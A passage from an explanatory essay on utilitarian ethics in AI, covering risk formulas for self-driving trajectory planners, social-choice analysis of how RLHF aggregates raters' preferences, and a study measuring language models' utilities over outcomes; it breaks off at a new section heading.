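Before comparing trajectories, the program rejects any that the car physically can't follow, that would lead to a collision or that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save.

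The program compares the remaining trajectories on risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If none remain, it chooses from the next best group and considers only risk. A risk limit of zero wouldn't work, because almost any movement carries some risk and the car would never set off.

A utilitarian has no fixed limit on risk, because a large enough benefit can justify a high risk. If Lena were having a heart attack, overtaking might be worth the risk. The limit is easier to defend as a safeguard against the planner's errors, such as a badly chosen weight for saving time. Geisslinger and colleagues don't say what the limit should be. A follow-up study, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023), found in simulations that lower limits can reduce risks.

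### The four terms

The cost of risk combines four terms. Here n is the number of road users, and Rᵢ and Hᵢ are the risk and the harm to road user i.

- **Mean risk**, which the researchers call the Bayes principle: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.
- **Equality**, the average gap between two people's risks: J_E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2), summed over all pairs.
- **Worst harm**: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1.
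- **Responsibility**: J_R = Σ rᵢ × Rᵢ, where rᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1 and is higher for people more responsible for the danger.

The total is

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R,

where each w is a weight that somebody has to choose.

Suppose trajectory 1 keeps the car well away from the truck, with a risk of 0.01 to Lena and 0.09 to Karim. Trajectory 2 moves closer to the truck and puts 0.055 on each of them. If we leave out the last two terms and give the others a weight of 1, the costs are:

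| | Mean risk | Equality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Trajectory 2 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.055 |

A utilitarian car takes trajectory 1 because the average risk is lower. Adding the equality term makes it take trajectory 2, even if that term has only a little over a sixteenth of the weight of mean risk. The equality term compares people's chances of injury, regardless of who is actually injured, so including it could also lead to the coin toss that Diamond thought Una and Vic deserved.

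Giving equality too much weight can make the car choose an option that is more dangerous for everyone. Suppose one option exposes two people to risks of 0.01 and 0.05, and another exposes both to a risk of 0.06. If mean risk and inequality have equal weights, the first option's total is 0.07, from a mean of 0.03 plus a difference of 0.04. The second option's total is 0.06, so the car chooses it, although both people would be safer under the first. This choice would break Harsanyi's rule that a planner should follow unanimous preferences. The problem can arise whenever the equality term has more than half the weight of mean risk, because increasing the safer person's risk then lowers the total.

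The mean also causes a problem when the program combines it with the time the car saves. Trajectory 1 has a mean risk of 0.05 with two people on the road. If eight pedestrians are also standing safely in the distance, the mean falls to 0.01, although Lena and Karim are in as much danger as before. The time saved then counts for five times as much relative to their safety. The researchers divide by n so that the size of the term doesn't depend on how many people are nearby, but a utilitarian comparing risk with time would use the sum.

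The worst-harm term comes from Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off, and it ignores probability. In one of Geisslinger's examples, two people will either suffer certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5, or each have a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1. The gamble has the lower mean risk (0.5 rather than 0.55), but the worst-harm term favours the certain injuries, and would still do so if the chance of harm in the gamble were one in a million. Combining the worst-harm term with the other terms limits this problem, as does a γ above 1, which makes the term smaller.

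### A discount for people who cause danger

The responsibility term gives a person's risk less weight in the mean when that person is responsible for avoiding the collision. To check whether a cyclist is breaking the rules, the program calculates the area he could reach while obeying traffic law. If a possible collision lies outside that area, he is responsible for avoiding it. Motor vehicles always have some responsibility because of their mass, and so does a car that might run into the one in front.

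If Karim had swerved illegally and his r were 0.4, his risk of 0.09 would count as 0.054 in the mean. Classic utilitarianism counts his injury fully whatever he has done, but it could support the discount as a rule if the discount discouraged people from stepping in front of cars they knew would stop. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that responsibility is hard to judge. They contrast a careless pedestrian with one who runs into the road because somebody is chasing him, but a car would probably treat the two alike.

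This part of the formula is also easy to get wrong. One copy of the preprint has J_B instead of J_R, so the last term would cancel the utilitarian one. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has the right symbol but doesn't divide the last term by n. With two road users and an r of 0.6, each unit of the responsible person's risk would then count as 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the car could lower its cost by endangering that person. The 2024 thesis adds the division, so each unit counts as (1 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2.

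### Two thousand simulated drives

Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were deliberately dangerous. The ethical planner gave equal weight to mean risk, equality and worst harm. A selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner didn't account for risk.

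Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The standard planner created the highest risks for everyone. The ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but it put other people at less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists also suffered less total harm with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, but the total for all other road users was similar.

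The weights in this test were only examples. Geisslinger later took weights from an online survey in which people chose between two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. The average weights from 247 people were 0.53 for mean risk, 0.35 for worst harm and 0.12 for equality. About 81 per cent of them gave nine answers that all fitted some set of weights. But participants differed widely, most were German and 80 per cent were men, so the averages don't represent road users in general.

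The thesis reports the total harm in the same 2,000 scenarios for six planners:

| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
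| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The utilitarian planner caused the least total harm, as expected. Adding the equality and worst-harm terms, which were meant to protect pedestrians and cyclists, reduced harm to them by only 0.08 units and raised total harm by 0.31. The worst-harm planner did almost as badly as the one that ignored risk, even though people in the survey gave worst harm about a third of the weight.

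The ethical planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one. Part of that harm moved to people in other vehicles, whose total rose from 3.16 to 4.23.

Small differences in the table may not mean much, because they come from a limited number of crashes. The other road users followed fixed tracks and never reacted to the car, so one of them might slowly drive into the back of it. Only the car could avoid a collision, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of both tests. They developed the planner at TUM, which announced that it would test the software in street traffic with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

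### Learning to limit risk

Li and Okhrin trained a driving agent called EthicAR by reinforcement learning, using the same mean-risk, equality and worst-harm terms at equal weights. They left out responsibility. The agent earns rewards for making progress, keeping to a suitable speed and reaching its destination, and it loses points for collisions, especially with pedestrians or cyclists. It also has to keep its expected total of ethical costs, D, below a limit η. During training, it maximises

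expected reward − λ × (D − η),

where λ acts as a price on risk. The training method raises this price when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is within the limit. Designers don't have to set this price themselves, but they do have to choose η. If the agent stays within the limit, the price can fall to zero. The ethical costs then give it no further reason to reduce risk, although it still loses points for collisions. A utilitarian would always count a reduction in risk as a benefit.

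Serious dangers were rare in the training data, so the researchers had the agent learn more often from moments when it had badly misjudged its rewards or costs. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo and tested it on 75 new ones. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

| Agent | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, ethical costs | 0.029 | 0.071 |
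| EthicAR, selfish costs | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Standard agent, no ethical costs | 0.082 | 0.398 |

In one scenario, the standard agent tried to squeeze past a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, while EthicAR stayed behind.

The large gap between the standard agent and the other two is more convincing than the gap between the ethical and selfish versions, because results varied a lot between scenarios. The training method also mattered, and giving an agent a cost that includes everyone doesn't guarantee that it will learn to protect them. In a simpler agent without a memory of earlier moments, the ethical costs led to a higher risk to others than the selfish costs did under the same limit (0.213 against 0.158).

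### Balancing risks or offsetting victims

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. For unavoidable accidents, the rules prohibit both distinctions based on personal features such as age and offsetting victims against one another. But the commission said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also said that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

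Geisslinger thinks these rules allow a benefit to one person to outweigh a risk to another. The best argument for this view is that nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. If Karim sometimes drives and Lena sometimes cycles, a policy that lowers average risk may make both safer over their lifetimes, in which case neither is sacrificed for the other.

That argument gets weaker as a crash gets closer. Suppose the car can no longer stop and will hit either one person, causing a harm of 0.9, or two people, causing a harm of 0.6 each. Under the mean-risk term, the car hits the one person, because 0.9 is less than the total of 1.2. The same formula divided a small risk between Lena and Karim, but here the probabilities are 1 and the victims are identifiable. An expert group appointed by the European Commission describes such dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and recommends using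 several shared ethical principles.

A programmer who accepts the German prohibition would need a separate rule for when balancing becomes offsetting. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. If the threshold were a 90 per cent chance of a collision, the car could trade people's risks at 89 per cent but not at 91. A utilitarian would say this shows that the distinction has no moral importance. Defenders of the distinction can reply that laws often need a line between similar cases, and that people may reasonably refuse to let a machine select them as a victim even if they accept a share of ordinary risk.

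### The car people want to buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported surveys in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others. But people preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers no matter what. Geisslinger points out that this preference gives manufacturers an incentive to build such cars.

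We can use the thesis's totals to show why this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Lena and Karim each own a self-driving car, and each is sometimes a passenger in their own car and sometimes on the road near the other's. We add the harm that Lena suffers in her own car to the harm that Karim's car does to her:

| | Karim's car is ethical | Karim's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Lena's car is ethical | 9.48 + 5.73 = 15.21 | 9.48 + 6.57 = 16.05 |
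| Lena's car is selfish | 8.97 + 5.73 = 14.70 | 8.97 + 6.57 = 15.54 |

Lena and Karim are each safer with a selfish car, whatever the other buys. But if both buy one, each suffers 15.54 units of harm, compared with 15.21 if neither does.

Bonnefon and his colleagues found that people disapproved of a law requiring self-driving cars to be ethical, and would be less willing to buy one under such a law. If these cars were much safer than human drivers, a utilitarian would have to consider the deaths caused by slower sales. Letting people buy selfish cars might then do more good than requiring ethical ones.

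Li and Okhrin's results suggest that buyers may not always have to choose between an ethical car and one that is safer for them. Under the two stricter limits, the ethical version of EthicAR was also safer for its own passengers than the selfish version, perhaps because keeping clear of other people prevents crashes that would hurt both sides. Under the loosest limit, the selfish version was safer for its passengers, with a risk of 0.025 compared with 0.031 for the ethical version.

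## Language models trained on many people's preferences

Geisslinger surveyed 247 people about how a car should divide risk. Companies that build language models collect people's judgments on a much larger scale and train the models on them. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer raters choose.

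Raters often want different things, so the method has to combine their preferences. A utilitarian would want the model to give the answers with the highest average utility for its users. Utility here means strength of preference, and the only evidence of it is which answers people pick.

### From choices to a reward

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to write by predicting text. It then has three steps:

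1. Raters choose between pairs of answers.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer, so that its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. They train the language model to give answers with high scores, but penalise it for moving far from the model they started with, called the reference model.

The second step needs a formula that connects scores to choices. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer x to answer y with probability

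P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [u(x) − u(y)])).

Here u(x) is the answer's utility for the rater, and β, the temperature, sets how consistently she picks the answer she likes better. A higher temperature means more consistent choices, despite the name. At a temperature of 5, she picks each answer 50 per cent of the time if their utilities are equal, and she picks the one she likes better 73 per cent of the time if the gap in utility is 0.2, 95 per cent if it is 0.6 and 99.3 per cent if it is 1.

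In the third step, the developers maximise

average reward − γ × (divergence from the reference model),

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure that Berdoz and Wattenhofer used for errors in a world model, and γ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty helps to stop the language model from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

The formula describes one rater, but developers pool all raters' choices and fit a single set of rewards to them. The reward model therefore describes an imaginary person whose tastes best explain the pooled choices.

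### A mild majority and a minority with more at stake

Suppose people ask a language model for a recipe. It can give a short recipe (x) or a longer one that warns about ingredients that often cause allergies (y). At a temperature of 5, users would choose as follows:

| | Utility of x | Utility of y | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% without allergies | 0.6 | 0.4 | 73.1% |
| 30% with allergies | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.7% |
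| Average | 0.48 | 0.52 | 52.6% |

The recipe with warnings has higher average utility, but the short recipe wins 52.6 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model therefore gives the short recipe a higher score, and more data would only make the developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

The mistake comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A utility gap of 0.2 moves a user's choices 23 points away from an even split. A gap of 0.6, three times as large, moves them only 45 points, less than twice as far. Weighted by group size, the majority shifts the combined choices by 0.7 × 23 = 16 points and the minority shifts them back by 0.3 × 45 = 14. If the shifts had been proportional to the utility gaps, the minority would have won, because 0.3 × 0.6 is more than 0.7 × 0.2.

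Stronger preferences among the minority wouldn't change this result. Even if users with allergies chose the warnings every time, the short recipe would still win 0.7 × 73.1 ≈ 51 per cent of comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with the same proportions in which pooled training favours the majority's choice however large the minority's loss becomes.

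### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of failure using an idea from the study of voting. They divide the greatest possible average utility by the average utility a training method achieves. In the recipe example, the ratio is 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible groups of users, so a distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the greatest possible average utility.

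They prove that no method can guarantee this if it gets one comparison from each user. However many users there are, the distortion is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 at a temperature of 5.

To see why, suppose a model can give any of a thousand answers. About 2.47 per cent of users rate one special answer 1 and all the others 0. The rest rate the special answer 0 and all the others 0.01. When users compare the special answer with any other, the few who prefer it choose it almost every time, and the rest choose it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel out, so the special answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another.

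In every pair, the two answers are therefore preferred equally often. The data don't identify the special answer, so any method's choice is a guess and will almost always be an ordinary answer. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for the others, which gives the ratio of 2.53.

The same number, 2.53, comes directly from the curve. Near the middle, each extra 0.01 of utility moves a rater's choices by 1.25 percentage points, which is 2.53 times the average of 0.49 points per 0.01 over the whole range from 0 to 1.

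Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds when each user makes several comparisons, even though a method could then use information about which choices tend to come from the same people. Their result applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. Most sensible voting rules meet this condition, and so does RLHF.

The bound gets worse as raters become more consistent, because raters who always choose their favourite reveal only the order of their preferences. Inconsistent choices also give some information about how much raters care, since people pick the answer they like less more often when they like the two almost equally. If people pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1 per cent of the time, the temperature is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

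### Borda scores and the reference model

RLHF can do worse than this bound because of how it handles more than two answers. In an election under the Borda rule, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. For pairwise data, an answer's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pooled Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers in the same order as Borda scores do. So if developers removed the penalty for moving away from the reference model, RLHF would always choose the answer with the highest Borda score.

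Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda rule's distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable bound. At a temperature of 5, the unavoidable bound is about 2.53, so the rule's distortion is at most about 6.4. The bound is squared because the same factor enters the proof twice. The winner wins at least half its comparisons, so its average utility is at least 1/2.53 of a typical opponent's. The proof then compares the winner with the best answer indirectly, through the opponents that both were compared with, and this introduces the factor again. Gölz and colleagues also show that at high temperatures the rule's distortion can be about twice the unavoidable bound.

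A Borda score depends on which opponents an answer meets, and this matters much more once the penalty is back. Suppose people ask for a dinner recipe, and 3 per cent of them are allergic to fish:

| | Full fish recipe | Rough outline of the fish recipe | Boiled rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3% with the allergy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.97 | 0.194 | 0.03 |
| Wins against the full recipe | – | 3.2% | 3.6% |

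Raters would prefer the outline to the rice 71 per cent of the time if they compared the two. But suppose 99 per cent of the answers in the raters' pool are full fish recipes, perhaps because a better model wrote them. Nearly all the evidence about the outline and the rice then comes from the rare times raters prefer one of them to the full recipe. This happens slightly more often with the rice, so the reward model scores the rice above the outline.

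This does no harm if the language model can learn to give the full recipe. But suppose the reference model almost never gives the full recipe, and instead gives the outline half the time and recommends boiled rice the other half. A limit on how far training can move the model from the reference model can allow it to shift between those two answers but not to reach the full recipe. RLHF then trains the model to recommend boiled rice to everyone, although the outline would have given users about 6.5 times as much utility on average.

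Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with the temperature. At a temperature of 10, the ratio exceeds 600 if the minority is the right size. If the developers choose which pairs to show, instead of drawing the two answers independently, the ratio has no upper limit at any temperature. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in their analysis.

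We can't infer from these worst cases how much utility current models lose. The fish example also depends on a big mismatch between the answers raters see and the answers the reference model gives. Developers can avoid that mismatch by having raters compare the reference model's own answers, but nobody has yet worked out RLHF's distortion in that case.

The same problem could affect rankings of language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to all their choices. In principle, the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns Gölz and colleagues because the scores can depend heavily on which pairs visitors see.

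### Why Nash learning does better

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. It treats training as a game between two language models that must both stay close to the reference model. Each model produces an answer, and its payoff is how much more often raters prefer its answer than the other model's. The developers use a strategy from the game's Nash equilibrium.

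Without the limit on distance from the reference model, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. When the three residents voted on the library, the pool and the cinema, each building lost to one of the others, so maximal lotteries would give each a one in three chance.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable bound, whatever the reference model and whichever pairs the raters see. Because the game is symmetric, a model that plays an equilibrium strategy wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against any opponent within the limit, including the one with the greatest average utility. By the slope argument, it must therefore deliver at least 1/2.53 of that opponent's average utility. RLHF loses the factor of 2.53 twice because it compares answers indirectly, through other answers, while Nash learning compares the two models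 directly.

In the fish example, neither player can reach the full recipe, so the game is mostly between the outline and the rice, and Nash learning picks the outline. But Nash learning doesn't help with the allergy warnings, because with only two answers, the equilibrium is to give the one that wins more than half the time, which is still the short recipe.

### The comparison inside the temperature

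The examples so far rest on the assumption that a point of utility is worth the same to everyone. Gölz and colleagues build this assumption into their model by giving every user the same temperature and keeping all utilities between 0 and 1.

A rater's choices depend only on the temperature multiplied by the gap in utility. Users with allergies chose the warnings 95 per cent of the time, so this product is about 3. If their temperature is 5, the gap is 0.6. But perhaps these users always read labels carefully, and their temperature is really 15. The gap is then only 0.2, so the short recipe has the greater total utility after all, and RLHF produced the right result by favouring it. We could not learn which temperature is correct from any number of comparisons of this kind.

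A shared temperature therefore treats consistent answers as strong preferences. This resembles Edgeworth's proposal to measure happiness in the smallest steps a person can notice, which gave Otto more weight because he could tell more meals apart. A rater who reads quickly or works in a second language will make more random choices, so the method will treat her as caring less than a careful rater with the same amount at stake.

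Limiting ratings to between 0 and 1 is less restrictive than the 0–1 normalisation that relative utilitarians use, because a user who hardly cares can rate every answer between 0.5 and 0.6. But the limits still cap how strong a preference any user can express. If a wrong answer about a drug could kill one user and would mildly annoy another, the first user's ratings of the right and wrong answers can differ by at most 1.

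Distortion also depends on where zero utility is set, because it is a ratio. If we add 1 to every utility in the allergy example, the recipe with warnings still has the greater total, but the ratio falls from 1.08 to 1.52/1.48, or about 1.03. A distortion of 2.53 is therefore only as meaningful as the choice of zero.

In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) describe each option by a list of features and each person by the weight she puts on each feature. They need a common scale, so they make each person's weights add up to 1, which they interpret as giving everyone equal influence. Without some such restriction, one voter could care so much about one feature that the option with the greatest total utility would always be her favourite, and no one could tell this from the rankings.

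Their model assumes that each person ranks every option, with no random errors. With d features, the distortion of their best randomized rule grows only with the square root of d, however many options there are. This is useful for language models, which can give a practically unlimited number of answers. Adding copies of an option, which caused a problem when the architect submitted five designs for the cinema, doesn't weaken the guarantee either.

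### Utilities for sure outcomes

Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximising average utility. They admit in a footnote that their utilities concern sure outcomes, while the theorem concerns preferences between lotteries.

This gap matters because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so its users face a lottery. Suppose a user's choices between pairs of answers imply a utility of 0 for a useless answer, 0.5 for a decent one and 1 for an excellent one. A model that gives her a useless or an excellent answer with equal probability then has the same expected utility as one that always gives her a decent answer. But she never chose between those two models, and she may well prefer the reliable one. The developers would have to ask raters about gambles between answers, as health economists ask patients about risky cures, to get the utilities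 that Harsanyi added up.

### The Sign Estimator

When pooled comparisons can't reveal the average utility, a developer can add an assumption about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are symmetric around the average, so for every user who likes x more than the average user does, another likes it less by the same amount. Economists' standard models of varied tastes often assume this too. If tastes are symmetric, x has a higher average utility than y exactly when x wins more than half of the comparisons between them.

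Standard training doesn't make good use of this fact, because it fits the reward to *how often* raters choose each answer. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the resulting reward is a weighted average of the raters' preferences, with more weight on raters whose choices are harder to predict. If one rater picks her favourite of two answers 73 per cent of the time and another picks hers 95 per cent of the time, the first rater's choice has more than four times the variance of the second's. A rater's weight falls towards zero as her preferences get stronger.

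The Sign Estimator changes only how developers fit the reward model. They choose the rewards that correctly predict the winner in the most comparisons, ignoring how confident each prediction was. An exact search would take too long, so they use a smooth approximation. If tastes are symmetric, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

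The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was a persona that other researchers had built from a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities to these estimates and treated their average as the truth:

| | Standard training | Sign Estimator |
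|---|---|---|
| Angle between the estimated and true average preferences | 63° | 42° |
| Pairs on which the estimate picks the wrong answer | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The same, with the variance of the personas' utilities scaled up 12 times | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The Sign Estimator also beat a more complicated method that sorts raters into groups and fits a reward model to each group. The personas' tastes weren't exactly symmetric, so the Sign Estimator seems to tolerate some departure from its symmetry assumption.

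But it would still choose the recipe without warnings. Preferences for that recipe are +0.2 for 70 per cent of users and −0.6 for the other 30 per cent, which is far from symmetric around the average of −0.04. Preferences are likely to be this lopsided whenever a minority has much more at stake, and those are the cases where a utilitarian most needs to know how strong they are. The experiment also can't test whether utilities are comparable between people, because the researchers calculated the true average using the Bradley-Terry formula with the same amount of randomness for every persona.

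### Maximising the total with a limit on harm

Another approach is to estimate each person's preferences separately and decide openly how to combine them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) do this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* for systems that repeatedly choose between two options. Like Ge and colleagues, they describe options by their features and people by the weights they put on those features. They summarise a system by its "impact", a list of how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than a coin toss would. To calculate a person's welfare, they multiply each of her weights by the matching entry in the list and add up the results.

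This makes the planner's problem much easier. Welfare depends on a model's internal settings in complicated ways, but it is just a weighted sum of the entries in the impact list. The set of possible impacts is also convex, meaning any mixture of two possible impacts is itself possible. Standard methods can therefore find the impact with the greatest total welfare, and the planner can add rules, such as requiring that nobody end up worse off than under a coin toss.

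Suppose a program sends donated food to one of two charities in each of two kinds of case. The table shows how two people, Gita and Hugo, would fare compared with a coin toss:

| | Gita | Hugo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the nearer charity in case 1 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Always pick the poorer charity in case 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Both | +3 | −1 | +2 |

A utilitarian program would do both, and Hugo would be worse off than under a coin toss. If the planner forbids making Hugo worse off, the program should pick the nearer charity in case 1 only five times out of six. That reduces its effects there by a third, to +2.67 for Gita and −2 for Hugo. Overall, Gita then gets +1.67 and Hugo gets 0, so the limit on harm lowers the total from 2 to 1.67.

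Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a limit like this always has the same effect as giving more weight to the people it protects. Here, the effect is the same as counting each unit of Hugo's welfare as 1⅓ units. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, and a planner who sets a limit on harm is choosing them indirectly. If she makes the limit as strict as possible for everyone, she follows Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off person and uses total welfare only to break ties.

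The researchers tried this on real choices from four sources. People had chosen which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, which group of characters should survive a trolley problem (in which a runaway vehicle will kill one group or the other), and which of two language-model answers was better. The table shows how well the fitted weights predicted choices that the researchers had held back. The last column shows how closely two estimates agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, when the researchers used two halves of the data to work out how each person's participation affected everyone else:

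| | Choices per person | Correct predictions | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 0.90 |
| Donated food | 45 | 79.5% | 0.46 |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 0.08 |
| Language-model answers | 57 | 74.5% | 0.39 |

The kidney results are fairly reliable. People changed their answers to about 7 per cent of repeated questions, so no method could predict their choices perfectly. The trolley results are much weaker. Random guessing would predict half of those choices, and on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the fitted weights did worse than assigning every choice a 50 per cent chance.

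People mostly disagreed about how much the features mattered in the kidney and food data, but they often wanted opposite things in the other two datasets. In the data on language-model answers, which came from 2,387 people, both the utilitarian system and standard RLHF left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. The limit on harm prevented this, but average welfare fell as the limit became stricter. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for this drop.

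The method still counts some people more than others, because the researchers fitted each person's weights with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives larger weights to people who answer more predictably. A limit at zero, the level of a coin toss, avoids part of this problem, because doubling all of Hugo's weights doesn't change whether he is above or below it. But doubling them does change how the planner trades his gains against Gita's above that level.

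### Raters who exaggerate

All these methods assume that raters choose honestly. But a rater who knows how the training works can often do better by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for RLHF, assuming the trained system gives each answer about as often as raters chose it. Raters can't state how strongly they prefer an answer, but they can exaggerate by picking their favourite every time, even when they only slightly prefer it.

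In the allergy example, exaggerating helps the people who care least. A user without allergies who answers honestly picks the short recipe 73 per cent of the time, so she can add 27 percentage points by always picking it. A user with allergies already picks the warnings 95 per cent of the time and can add only 5 points. If everybody exaggerates, the short recipe's share of choices rises from 52.6 to 70 per cent.

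At that point, nobody can exaggerate further, and the system acts as if it chose a rater at random for each prompt and gave the answer she prefers. Economists call this a random dictatorship. It is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. A majority vote on each decision is strategyproof too.

Both methods achieve this by ignoring how much people care. A random dictatorship can therefore lose almost all the achievable welfare, for example when most people slightly prefer one option and a few very strongly prefer the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in their four datasets, which contained no such extreme conflicts.

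As a compromise, Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest estimating each rater's preferences separately and using the median. A single rater who exaggerates wildly can barely move the median, though she could shift an average a long way. But the median also gives little weight to a minority whose strong preferences are real, because the method has no way to separate them from exaggerated ones.

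How much dishonest rating matters in practice probably depends on who the raters are. Someone paid by the hour to compare recipes has little reason to lie. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products has much more reason to, as does a political group that wants the chatbot to take its side.

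## Do language models have utilities of their own?

Raters' choices shape how a language model answers, but we can also ask the model itself to choose between options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any chooser whose preferences satisfy its axioms, so we can test whether a model's choices are consistent enough to give it a utility scale. In this section, utility means strength of preference, and "the model prefers x to y" means only that it picks x more often, not that it wants or feels anything.

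### Five hundred outcomes in pairs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the outcomes. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they concentrated on pairs whose outcomes the model seemed to value about equally.

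They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average, μ, with a standard deviation, σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50 per cent when the averages are equal. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while a kayak has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then 1, so the model should pick the horse Φ(0.8) = 79 per cent of the time. The method resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, except that each outcome has its own amount of randomness.

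### How well the choices fit together

If a model chose at random, any three outcomes would have a one in four chance of forming a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. This is limited evidence of consistent preferences, because many of the comparisons are easy. Almost any ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid strike, and cycles are unlikely when outcomes differ so much in value.

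More surprisingly, the utilities models gave to lotteries came closer to expected utility as the models became more capable. Suppose a model's choices give $0 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1. Mazeika and colleagues could then add "a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of $0" to the list and work out its utility from further choices. An expected utility maximiser should put it at 0.5. The method doesn't guarantee this, because the scale for sure outcomes comes from how consistently the model chooses, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale comes from gambles. More capable models also came closer to expected utility when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example by judging which Democrat might win the 2028 presidential election.

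The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. More than 60 per cent of the time, the largest models named the option with the highest utility on their own scale. So the scale predicts more than choices between two given options, although it fails on a large minority of the open questions.

Some models often gave the same letter even when the order of the options was swapped. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. But it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left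 out of the fitting.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

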